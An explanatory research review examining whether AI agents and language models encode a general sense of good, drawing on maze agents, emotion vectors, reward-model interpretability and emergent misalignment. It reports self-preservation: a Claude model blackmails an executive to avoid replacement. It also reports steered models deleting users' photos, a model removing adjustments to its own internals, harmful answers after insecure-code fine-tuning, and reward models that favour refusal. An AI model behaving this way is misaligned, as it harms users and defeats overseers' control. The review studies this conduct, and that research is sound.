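| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | Same edit with random vectors | Agent pushes the box along the long route | Same edit with random vectors |
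|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits changed what the agent did without making the long route any more rewarding. The vector for "left" is the same at every square, so these representations are general across squares, but they represent directions rather than value.

The study also raises a difficulty for the fourth view. The agent appears to drop routes that turn out to be blocked, so it must have some way of marking a plan as bad. An algorithm that only strengthens earlier computations can evidently produce an agent that plans, and a general measure of how good a plan is may be useful to an agent that compares plans. The edits can't show whether this agent has such a measure.

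A game called Keys and Chests gives clearer support for target-specific goals. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. Keys were scarce during training, with two chests for every key. In the test there were two keys for every chest, yet the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. A correct estimate of expected reward would give the extra keys no value, and fetching them delayed the reward, so a learned tendency to collect keys is the simpler explanation. However, the agent may have estimated future reward incorrectly in this unfamiliar situation.

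It can be hard to tell which feature of a target a goal is tied to. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time, so it had learned to pursue the colour more than the shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, most of them with a second stage of training on another object, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects.

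A single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often in 89.73 percent of pairs held back from the fitting. Brown and Young also modelled how the scores arise from the objects' features. If an agent starts with no preferences and learns all features equally easily, then training it on object g gives another object x the value

$$v(x) = v(g)\,\frac{\phi_x \cdot \phi_g}{|\phi_g|^2}$$

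where φ is a list with a 1 for each feature that an object has and a 0 for each feature that it lacks. After training on a red cross, a red ring has one of the two rewarded features and gets half the cross's value. A black ring has neither and gets none. The full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others, and it allows training on one feature to affect another. Values from the first stage also persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked.

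The experiment measured behaviour, so it can show which features the reward made attractive but not how the agents represent them. The consistent scores don't establish a common currency, and the spread of value to similar objects doesn't establish that goals are tied to particular features. An agent could attach a general sense of good to "red" and "cross" and make the same choices.

### What small agents can show about language models

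A sceptic could say that these agents are too simple to tell us much about language models. The maze network was rewarded for reaching only one kind of object, so a general representation of value would have been of little use. Developers reward language models for proofs, working code and helpful answers, and the models already have concepts that apply to all of these. In the maze study by Han and colleagues, the vectors also affected confidence and refusals in unrelated conversations, which a habit specific to rulers would not explain.

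Supporters of the fourth view can reply that goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a generic signal, as the small agents show. This is plausible, because an actor can work without its critic, and editing information about one target can redirect it. But the experiments don't quite establish the claim, because researchers didn't look for a shared direction in the actor, remove it and check whether the agent still pursued its goals.

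Two results from language models also fit the fourth view. Gemma's choices hardly changed when Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector. The models that Jiang and colleagues trained often picked their word even when another word ranked higher on the value axis. But some other general measure could have guided the choices in both cases.

An agent trained from scratch on Crafter would be a better test than the maze network, because diamonds, water and food are unrelated but can all earn it rewards. Researchers could compute a vector for each in the actor's layers, measure how much the vectors overlap, and remove the shared part. If the agent then stopped pursuing all three but could still move and fight normally, reward alone would have produced a general sense of good. If the vectors barely overlapped, or the agent carried on as before, the shared directions in language models would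 be more likely to come from human text.

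## Whether good and bad form one dimension or several

A model can reduce a goal to "good" in general only if it has a single, general representation of good. If it represents pain, fear and failure along unrelated directions, punishment could make a card index painful, frightening or futile to the model, and each might lead to different behaviour. Saying only that training had made card indexes "bad" would then leave out most of its effect. But if pain, fear and failure lie mostly along one direction, a single number could describe how the model regards a card index, a wrong sum or an angry user.

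Some researchers have found that the difference between good and bad dominates a model's representations of emotion. Others have found a direction for pain that seems almost unrelated to fear or to bad feeling in general.

### One main dimension among many

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges and colleagues, 2023) reported a direction in the middle layers of language models that separates positive from negative text. But the tone of a text is only loosely related to how well the model is doing, since a model can summarise a gloomy novel very well.

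Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, computed a separate vector for each of 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 stories for each emotion and averaged its activations over those stories. They then subtracted the mean across all the emotions from each average, and removed the main directions in which the model's activations vary on neutral text.

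These vectors vary most along a line that runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, which accounts for 26 percent of their variation. For 45 emotions that people rated in an earlier study, position along this line correlates with rated pleasantness (r = 0.81). The next line accounts for 15 percent and roughly follows arousal, or the emotion's intensity (r = 0.66). Twenty-six percent is a lot for one dimension out of thousands, but 59 percent of the variation lies along neither line.

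The vectors also affect what the model prefers. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and gave each activity an Elo score, as in chess ratings. Steering towards "blissful" on the words of an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and steering towards "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had an even chance of being chosen would have about a 77 percent chance after the increase and 15 percent after the decrease.

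Open models have a similar direction. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) repeated the extraction and found that its correlation with human pleasantness ratings reached 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B and 0.76 in Apertus-8B. However, the correlation depends on the layer. In Apertus it is near zero through the first half of the network, while in Gemma it peaks early and, with one of the two sets of stories, almost vanishes by layer 18 of 42. The best directions at different layers are also often dissimilar. A model may therefore have one main good-or-bad dimension at some layers without having a single direction that represents "good" at every layer.

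Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found that emotions were spread much more evenly across dimensions. They measured the distance between two emotions by how accurately a simple classifier could tell them apart from a model's activations. In Gemma-2-9B, the differences among 20 emotions filled the equivalent of about 17 equally important dimensions, out of a possible 19. But their measure makes such a result likely, because the classifiers were right more than 90 percent of the time on average. Most pairs therefore count as almost equally far apart, and points at equal distances always spread evenly over the maximum number of dimensions.

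Their maps of the emotions are more informative. Neutral sits at the bottom of a V, with pleasant emotions on one arm and unpleasant ones on the other. Human ratings have the same shape, because very pleasant and very unpleasant emotions both tend to be intense. Put neutral at (0, 0), a good state at (1, a) and a bad state at (−1, a), where the second coordinate is intensity. The cosine between good and bad is then

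$$\frac{a^2 - 1}{a^2 + 1}$$

which is −0.6 for a = 1/2 and 0 for a = 1, although good and bad are exact opposites on the first coordinate in both cases. Imperfect opposition therefore doesn't prove that good and bad have separate dimensions. Intensity might also explain why rewarded, punished and neutral moves form a triangle in the maze study by Han and colleagues, if a ruler or a card index matters more to the model than a plain square.

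These results don't establish that a model uses the line as a single scale. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) tested this more directly with a vector that contrasts four pleasant states, such as contentment and relief, with four unpleasant ones, such as dread and weariness. A model wrote passages about two zones with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". It then processed the finished conversation again, with the vector added only during the passages about one zone. The text was the same in every condition and steering was off when the model chose a zone, so steering could affect the choice only through the stored results of the earlier processing. In five of seven models, positive steering made the steered zone more attractive and negative steering made it less so, in proportion to the steering strength.

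The effect was about as large when the passages described someone else's visit, so the model seems to represent the zone itself as good for anyone who might pick it, not only as a place where its own visit went well. This comes close to supporting the generic view, because a label with no meaning of its own became attractive through the same vector that separates contentment from dread. But the change came from steering rather than reward, and because the vector pools dread and weariness, we can't tell whether each would have a different effect on its own.

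### What a single number leaves out

Sofroniew and colleagues also put an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the role of an email assistant. It read that another system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed him in 22 percent of runs. Mild steering towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72 percent, and mild steering towards "calm" lowered it to zero.

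The model's preferences among activities follow a single good-to-bad dimension fairly well, but its behaviour under pressure depends on the particular emotion. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. If the model responded only to how good or bad things seemed, "sad" should have worked like a weaker form of "desperate". Steering away from "nervous" made blackmail more common, although nervousness is unpleasant. So even if punishment led the model to represent a card index as bad, we couldn't predict from this alone whether it would respond to one with desperate measures or with resignation.

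In dialogues, Sofroniew and colleagues found two sets of emotion directions, one for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another, nearly at right angles to it, for the emotions of the other person. The emotions are arranged in much the same way within each set. Neither set is specific to the assistant, because the same directions appear when two invented characters talk. If a model has a general direction for how well things are going for it, that direction would have to track the current speaker, including any character the model plays.

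### Is pain a separate kind of bad?

The best-known evidence that badness has several dimensions is the pain axis that Tagliabue and colleagues found in 25 models. Its cosine similarity is only 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion, so it looks almost independent of both.

But the method itself produces much of this independence, because it subtracts the average of five control groups: fear, negative emotion, bad events, harmless bodily sensations and neutral sentences. Let b be the badness that all unpleasant things share, and let pain, fear, negative emotion, bad events and bodily sensations each have a part of their own: p, f, e, w and s. Suppose that all six vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and put neutral sentences at zero. Pain is then b + p and fear is b + f, with a cosine of 1/2. Three of the five control groups contain b, so subtracting their average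 gives

$$v_{\text{pain}} = (b + p) - \tfrac{1}{5}(3b + f + e + w + s) = 0.4\,b + p - 0.2\,(f + e + w + s)$$

The subtraction removes more than half of the shared badness and also takes away a little fear. The cosine with fear becomes

$$\frac{0.4 - 0.2}{\sqrt{1.32}\,\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.12$$

which happens to be the published figure. Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report what happens when they build every direction from the same baseline.

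| How the directions are built | Pain and fear, measured | Pain and fear, toy model | Pain and negative emotion, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain from all controls, fear and negative emotion from neutral | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| All from neutral | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| All from the pooled controls | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The close match is partly luck, because the toy model doesn't remove the main directions of variation among the controls, a step that probably lowers the cosines further. Three of the five control groups describe bad things, so one of the removed directions is likely the difference between bad and not bad.

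With neutral sentences as the baseline throughout, pain is closer to negative emotion (0.77) than fear is (0.66). By this measure pain is a typical bad state, and the near-independence in the published axis is weak evidence about whether the model has a general "bad" dimension. The researchers still find a remainder specific to pain in every model they tested.

However, it may not reflect much processing by the models. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words it appears near in text. Averaging the vectors of a sentence's words separated pain from the controls with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models. The cosines also changed with the baseline in the same way. Both the shared badness and the remainder specific to pain are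 therefore present in word associations, before a network processes the sentence.

### Harm to the model and harm to the user

Word associations do much worse at explaining how the pain axis responds in conversation. Tagliabue and colleagues wrote 420 short conversations and scaled the scores to average zero in each model. On the pain axis, conversations in which the user mistreated the model, for example by gaslighting it or repeatedly rejecting its work, scored +0.43. Conversations in which the user was suffering scored −0.60, and ordinary requests scored −0.35. On the fear axis, conversations with suffering users scored higher (+0.38) than those with mistreatment (+0.16). The pain axis separated mistreatment from user suffering by 1.03, but four sets of word embeddings gave a gap of at most 0.30, and one of them reversed it.

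Threats to shut the model down scored +0.70 on fear but only +0.23 on pain, so the models seem to distinguish a threat from present mistreatment, a distinction that a single measure of how badly things were going would miss.

The researchers also had users aim the same insults at themselves, as in "I'm an idiot" instead of "You're an idiot". This removed about half of the rise above ordinary conversations, so the response depends on the target of the insults as well as their wording. Another control suggests that the axis responds to more than harm. Conversations in which the user praised, comforted or validated the model scored −0.03, which is 0.32 above ordinary requests, or about two-fifths of the rise that mistreatment produces. Part of the response may therefore reflect that the user is talking about the model.

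The result also depends on the layer. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) reports three other tests of the direction, on Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. They gave some support for it in early and middle layers but contrary results in late ones.

### The relief button

If the axis worked like pain in animals, a model with the vector added should try to get the vector removed. Tagliabue and colleagues tested this in three Qwen 2.5 models, which they had first fine-tuned to stop denying that they have feelings. The model had to press one of two buttons. One button was described as relieving the model's pain, often while making someone else worse off, and the other as flipping a switch connected to nothing. The relief button actually removed the vector for some of the steered models and did nothing for others.

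The steered 32-billion-parameter model chose relief in 54.7 percent of trials when doing so also deleted the user's poems and photos of their children. It did so in 15.3 percent of trials with a random vector and never without steering. Other results count against interpreting this as a desperate attempt to escape. When relief had no downside, the steered model chose it less often than the unsteered model did (56 against 86 percent). When the button deleted the photos and offered no relief, the steered model pressed it even more often, in 75 percent of trials. Models did press again more often when the steering stayed on, but the difference was almost as large with random vectors.

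The choices are still useful for comparing different kinds of bad, because the researchers also added fear and sadness vectors of the same length. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the 32-billion-parameter model chose the destructive button.

| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0 | 13 | 3 | 59 | 75 |
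| Delete the user's photos, or their spam | 0 | 19 | 16 | 61 | 94 |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 83 |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1 | 15 | 15 | 36 | 88 |

Fear has no more effect here than a random push. Over a wider set of ten choices, sadness acts much like a weaker version of pain, except in the choices with a lamp. Ferrara found the same contrast in that model, which deleted the photos instead of turning on the lamp in 80 to 83 percent of trials under pain and 16 to 29 percent under sadness. A single good-or-bad number can't explain this pattern, because all three vectors should then have pushed the model in the same direction, even if by different amounts.

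When asked which button was better to press and which was worse, the steered model named the harmful button for both in 52 percent of cases. It may have picked whichever description mentioned something terrible, so we shouldn't conclude that pain made it want to do harm. The effects also depend on a narrow range of steering strengths. At half the strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times the strength, they depended on which button came first.

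One comparison suggests that the shared part of badness may be what motivates escape. Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo-2-32B a tool that would remove an unexplained "adjustment" to its internals. The model regularly used it to remove negative steering along their pooled vector, and more often than it did for random directions. In earlier runs of this kind, the rate was 21 to 35 percent of turns. When Tagliabue and colleagues tried the same tool with the pain vector, the model used it on only 2 to 5 percent of turns, compared with 7 to 9 percent for a random vector.

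The runs were separate, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. But the pain vector lacks most of what pain shares with other bad states, because the method removed it, while Berg and Kaiser's vector consists largely of what bad states share. Steering with a pain vector built by comparison with neutral sentences would restore the shared part. If the model then began to remove the steering, general badness would be the motive, and the part specific to pain would only affect the details of the behaviour.

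### Early bad news and late good news

Good and bad might also be separate because models compute them at different layers. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, gave three small models sentences such as "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today", the same sentence with "rejected", and a neutral version about receiving an email. While a model processed the neutral sentence, Venkatesh replaced its activations at one layer with those from the good or bad version, then measured how far the model's next-word prediction shifted towards words like "congratulations" and away from words like "okay" and "sorry". The effect of good news peaked at layers 53 to 66 percent of the way through the network, and the effect of bad news peaked at 14 to 27 percent.

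This could come from vocabulary, as Venkatesh acknowledges, since a word like "rejected" may be easier to recognise without context. The study also locates the peak at the layer where the replacement produces the maximum change in score, which may be wrong for bad news. Bad news should lower the score, so unless the sign is reversed for these sentences, the maximum will fall at a layer where bad news has little effect. The steering results are consistent with this problem. A vector for good news, taken from its peak layer, made neutral prompts more positive in all three models, but the vector for bad news had a weak effect in the two Qwen models and the opposite of the expected effect in Llama.

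Even if the difference in depth is real, good and bad could still lie on a single scale. A model could recognise bad news in early layers and good news in late ones, then represent both along the same direction in later layers. Researchers could test this by fitting a direction to activations for only neutral and good news at one late layer, then checking whether it also separates neutral from bad news, with bad news on the opposite side of neutral from good news.

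### General and specific value in the brain

The human brain seems to have both a general signal for reward and signals for particular rewards. In *Identity-Specific Coding of Future Rewards in the Human Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2015), Howard and colleagues taught people that certain cues predicted appetising food odours, varying both the odour and its value. Patterns of brain activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, represented the value of a particular expected odour. Patterns in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, nearer the midline, represented value in a form common to different odours.

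The evidence from language models fits a similar arrangement, with a shared good-or-bad component and separate parts specific to pain, fear or desperation. It rules out neither the generic view nor the target-specific one, because nobody has measured how much of a learned goal lies in each part. The odour experiment suggests a way to measure this in the maze. Two emoji could each bring a large reward in some mazes and a small one in others, and a line in the prompt would state the amounts. Researchers would train a probe to tell large rewards from small ones using one emoji, then test it on the other. If the probe transferred, the model would have a general measure of value that comes in degrees. Removing that measure and, separately, the part specific to each emoji would show which the model needs to keep pursuing its target.

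## What lies behind the single score of a reward model

A reward model is designed to score very different answers, such as a polite refusal, a working program and a comforting reply, on the same scale. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to every request, so developers train a network to score answers as people would. The score then serves as the reward for training a language model. If any network represents "good" in general, we might expect a reward model to do so.

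### From comparisons to a score

Developers usually start from an existing language model and replace its last step, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number, r. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the network learns to predict which one they preferred:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

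Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Training minimises the average of −log P over the pairs, where y is the answer people preferred. Each pair pushes the two scores apart in proportion to 1 − P, so a pair has little further effect once the network gives the preferred answer a probability of 88 percent.

The score itself is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations h at the end of the answer:

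$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

The constant b cancels out of every comparison, so the scale has no natural zero, just like the task utilities of Gilg and colleagues.

The direction w is generic by construction, because the score depends only on the component of h along w, and every preference in the training data has to act through it. If w separates good answers from bad ones in mathematics, safety and conversation, this only confirms that the training worked. The more interesting question is whether the features that contribute to the score are still separate in h or have already been merged by earlier layers.

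Suppose h has just two coordinates, helpfulness and harmlessness, with w = (1, 1) and b = 0. A clear guide to breaking into a neighbour's house has h = (2, −2), and an evasive reply has h = (0, 0). Both score 0, but their internal states are √8 ≈ 2.8 apart. If an earlier layer had added the two qualities and passed on only the sum, both answers would still score 0, but their internal states would be identical. We can't tell from the score which kind of network we have. In many models with eight billion parameters, h has 4,096 activations, so it can change along 4,095 independent directions without affecting the score.

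Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, examined two reward models of this size: Skywork, which has a single score, and ArmoRM, which combines scores for 19 separate objectives. In Skywork, the directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity had cosines of 0.53 to 0.92 with each other. This suggests a shared representation of quality, though some agreement is inevitable if each direction contrasts preferred with rejected answers, as seems likely, because training forces preferred answers to lie further along w.

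The steering results have a similar problem. Adding a vector for agreement to Skywork's activations raised the score by 1.00 per unit, and adding one for hedging raised it by 0.71. For all six concepts Nadaf tested, the effect per unit was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the concept's cosine with w. The formula for r predicts this ratio if the vector reaches the last layer roughly intact, so steering adds little to what the cosines already show.

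Nadaf also found that the components contributing most to Skywork's score are much the same for all four qualities, while ArmoRM's vary more. This could mean that training on a single score merges the qualities. However, a component's contribution was a poor guide to its importance. On one helpfulness pair, the last layer's feed-forward block contributed the most, but swapping in its activations from the other answer had almost no effect. Swapping in those of the first layer had a very large effect.

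### Helpfulness and harmlessness in the same neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied helpfulness and harmlessness, two qualities that often conflict. They used a public Anthropic dataset with separate comparisons for each quality, and trained reward models on the helpfulness comparisons, the harmlessness comparisons, or both. They did this for six small language models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, with three random seeds for each training set, which gave 54 reward models.

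For each reward model, the researchers set to zero the 10 percent of neurons with the highest average activation on its own kind of data. The table shows how often the models scored the right answer higher on two sets of prompts from XSTest, a test of excessive caution: harmless requests that contain alarming words, and requests that a model should refuse.

| Trained on | Should answer | Neurons off | Should refuse | Neurons off |
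|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.8% | 32.8% | 98.7% | 71.2% |
| Helpfulness | 91.4% | 70.1% | 11.5% | 27.5% |
| Both | 63.9% | 61.0% | 86.1% | 52.4% |

The reward models trained on harmlessness alone favoured refusal almost regardless of the request, and those trained on helpfulness alone favoured compliance almost as uniformly. Those trained on both did reasonably well on both sets, so they must represent something about whether a request is dangerous, as well as whether the answer is a refusal.

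Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons selected for each objective promote it and often suppress the other. Switching off the harmlessness neurons lowered accuracy by about 12 points across all the harmlessness tests and raised it slightly on the helpfulness tests. Switching off the helpfulness neurons lowered accuracy by 7 points on helpfulness and raised it by about 5 on harmlessness. But nearly every change in the two-way tests moved accuracy towards 50 percent, the level expected from guessing. A damaged reward model would do better on tests where it had been reliably wrong, even if none of its neurons suppressed anything. The scores also shrank towards zero, which fits this simpler explanation.

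The two sets of neurons overlap considerably. About 50 percent of the neurons in either set are in both, compared with 30 percent for random neurons drawn from the same layers. This is weaker evidence of shared content than it seems, because both reward models started from the same language model. A neuron that is active on almost any text would have a high average in both. Comparing each set with the most active neurons of the original language model would show how much of the overlap comes from reward-model training.

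Switching off the shared neurons in the reward models trained on both objectives reduced accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons found in only one set never reduced accuracy by more than 1.2 points.

Tanwar and Atanasova tested what the shared neurons represent by copying those neurons' activations from each of the two specialised reward models into the model trained on both objectives. They scored a test +1 if the two copies changed the result in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. The average was −0.5 on harmlessness tests, compared with +0.375 for random neurons, and close to zero on helpfulness tests. They take this as evidence that the two objectives store incompatible information in the same neurons.

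We would also expect this result if the neurons encoded only an overall judgement of how good an answer is. The specialised reward models disagree on many harmlessness tests, so transplanting that judgement from each would push the score in opposite directions. A better test would use some pairs of answers that differ only in helpfulness and others that differ only in harmlessness. If the same pattern in the shared neurons distinguished the answers in both kinds of pair, helpfulness and harmlessness would already have merged before reaching w.

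### The best and worst words

Another approach is to look at which answers score highest and lowest, without examining the inside of the network. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten leading open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. The vocabularies have about 128,000 tokens for reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

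Two reward models from the same developer gave very different results. The one built on Gemma scored "love", "wonder" and "hope" highest and gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code such as ".assertFalse". Low scores on a single scale can therefore go to things that are bad in quite different ways.

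Words for some minority groups also scored near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear often in the unsafe or rejected answers used for training. If so, the score partly reflects how often a word appeared in those answers, which is a poor measure of what people value. On a website where visitors rank things, people and concepts, "Black people" ranked about 200th of some 7,500 items, but its average rank among the reward models was about 6,600th.

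Words with pleasant associations generally scored higher. To test whether the score simply measures how pleasant a word is, the researchers also asked for the *worst* thing ever, and unpleasant words then scored higher. The second ranking wasn't simply the reverse of the first, because code fragments scored badly on both questions and noncommittal answers such as "depends" scored well on both.

At least two quantities must lie behind these scores. As a simple model, let q be how acceptable a word is as an answer to either question, and v how good the thing it names is:

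$$r_{\text{best}} = q + v, \qquad r_{\text{worst}} = q - v$$

Half the sum of the two scores gives q, and half the difference gives v. A code fragment has a very low q and a v near zero, while "love" has a high v. On this account, the reward model must keep v separate from q at least until it has processed the question, because a high v raises an answer's score for one question and lowers it for the other. Valence is then an input to the score rather than the score itself.

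Some of these associations predate reward-model training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) extended the method to 54 prompts and used word lists from psychology. Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", relatively high. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The language models that the reward models were built on already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words.

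The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. With more data, about 100,000 comparisons were enough to close most of the gap, but Qwen-based reward models still differed from both. This resembles the maze study by Han and colleagues, where training also built on associations the model already had. However, the reward-model experiments measured scores and word probabilities, so they don't show that training reuses an existing good-or-bad direction.

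### Taking the score apart

More direct evidence comes from attempts to split the score into features. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model around a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The score is then

$$r = \sum_i z_i\, w_i$$

where z_i is the strength of feature i in the answer and w_i is its weight. One feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, and another to ethical considerations. Changing a weight affects only the answers in which that feature is active. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted the weights of some safety features, scores shifted on the safety data they were targeting and hardly changed elsewhere.

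This reward model predicts preferences at least as well as conventional ones, so a reward model doesn't need to merge features to score well. But its features are separate by design, because the researchers trained the dictionary on an ordinary language model, froze it and connected it directly to the score. We therefore can't infer that ordinary reward models keep their features separate.

Others have looked for separate features in existing reward models. *SAFER* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find features related to safety. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for features related to formatting by comparing 500 answers with copies that had the same words but no Markdown, the markup for headings and bold text. Suppressing ten of these features in six reward models raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on test pairs where style makes the worse answer look better. The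 strongest formatting features were mostly in layers 1 to 3, but the researchers searched only the first ten layers because their autoencoders worked badly in later ones. Qualities that are separate in layer 3 could still merge before the score.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, avoided this problem by editing only w. They estimated a direction C in the last layer for each of several superficial attributes, such as length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and then reduced the part of w that lies along it:

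$$w' = w - \lambda\, \frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\, C$$

In a toy case where the two coordinates of h are correctness and length, with w = (1, 1), C = (0, 1) and λ = 1, the new weights are (1, 0), so length no longer affects the score. If an earlier layer had passed on only the sum of correctness and length, no change to w could have reduced the influence of one without the other.

The edits improved all five reward models that Liu and colleagues tested. Average accuracy rose by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three benchmarks designed to expose superficial preferences. The largest average gain was on a benchmark of pairs where style conflicts with human preference. One reward model's accuracy on it rose from 20.3 to 56.1 percent.

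This is the best evidence that the features are not fully merged when they reach the score. The separation is still far from perfect. After editing, average accuracy on one of the benchmarks was only 61 percent, and guessing would give 50. The experiment also separates style from substance, which are easier to tell apart than two kinds of substance, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

### What reaches the trained model

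When developers train a language model with these scores, they usually penalise it for moving too far from its starting point. Christian and colleagues give the ideal result of this training:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

Here π_base is the probability of answer y to prompt x before training, π_r is the probability afterwards, β sets how strongly the score counts, and Z_x makes the probabilities add up to 1. The break-in guide and the evasive reply both score 0, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If the guide was three times as likely as the evasive reply before training, it is still three times as likely afterwards. With β = 1, if one answer scores 2 points more than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other's by about 7.4.

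The trained model never receives h or w. The common scale is part of the training process, like a critic's value estimate, and developers can discard the reward model afterwards. So the existence of w is no evidence that the trained model has a general direction for "good".

Over many answers, however, a model can learn from the scores which features matter. If longer answers keep scoring higher, the model learns to write longer answers, even though no single score mentions length. When Liu and colleagues trained language models with one of their edited reward models, the language models were less wordy and less sycophantic, with similar overall quality. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B with three popular reward models, all meant to capture general quality in dialogue. With one, the model mainly learned to be accurate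 and use a varied vocabulary. The model learned to validate people's feelings with only one of the three.

How much a model learns from the scores also depends on the answers it writes during training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that learning is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the model's current answers, even if it ranks them correctly. With the group-average method that Han and colleagues used, for example, the model learns nothing from four answers that all score 3. A model can therefore learn more slowly from a more accurate reward model, and it can't learn a quality from the score at all if that quality never varies among its answers.

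*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* by Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) was an early attempt to find traces of the feedback inside the trained model. They defined learned feedback patterns as the changes in a model's activations that improve its performance on the task it was trained for. Their probes distinguished activations for positive examples from those for negative ones with at least 99.8 percent accuracy. When they tried to recover the exact reward for individual words, the rank correlation was only 0.02 to 0.09.

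The probes' high accuracy is limited evidence that they detected what training had rewarded. The positive and negative examples were rewrites of the same text that differed in how toxic, dangerous or biased they were, and a language model can probably tell such texts apart without any feedback. The probes did equally well on models trained to be helpful and on models trained to be toxic, for which Marks and colleagues swapped the labels, so they may have detected toxicity in both cases and not whether training had rewarded it.

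Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, found a similar problem in mathematical reasoning. They sorted a model's attempts by reward and trained a sparse autoencoder on the result. It separated good reasoning from bad with a silhouette score of 0.79, where 1 means two fully separate groups, while an autoencoder trained without the rewards scored 0.01. Most of the difference came from whether the solution was complete. High-scoring answers are usually complete, so a vector that contrasts them with low-scoring ones could easily represent completeness instead of quality.

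## Whether training on one behaviour spreads along a general good-or-bad direction

If reward makes things good in a general sense, training a model on one narrow behaviour should also change unrelated ones, and whether the trained behaviour is good or bad should predict how. Split the vector for each behaviour into a shared and a specific part as before, d_i = c_i g + s_i, with c_i positive for good behaviours and negative for bad ones. If training on behaviour i pushes the model along d_i, the effect on another behaviour j depends on the overlap

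$$d_i \cdot d_j = c_i c_j + s_i \cdot s_j$$

If c_i c_j dominates, training on one bad behaviour promotes all other bad behaviours, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Training promotes only behaviours with similar content if s_i · s_j dominates instead.

The maze study does not quite predict that training on insecure code would lead to other bad behaviour. In that study, reward connected a neutral emoji to the good end of an axis. If reward did the same for insecure code, the model would come to represent insecure code as good, which would not explain why it starts lying or giving dangerous advice. For bad behaviour to spread, insecure code has to stay at the bad end while training makes the model favour that end.

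### From insecure code to general misbehaviour

The best-known case of such spread is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports rates of 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the code alone can't be the cause.

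Other kinds of bad training data have similar effects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent.

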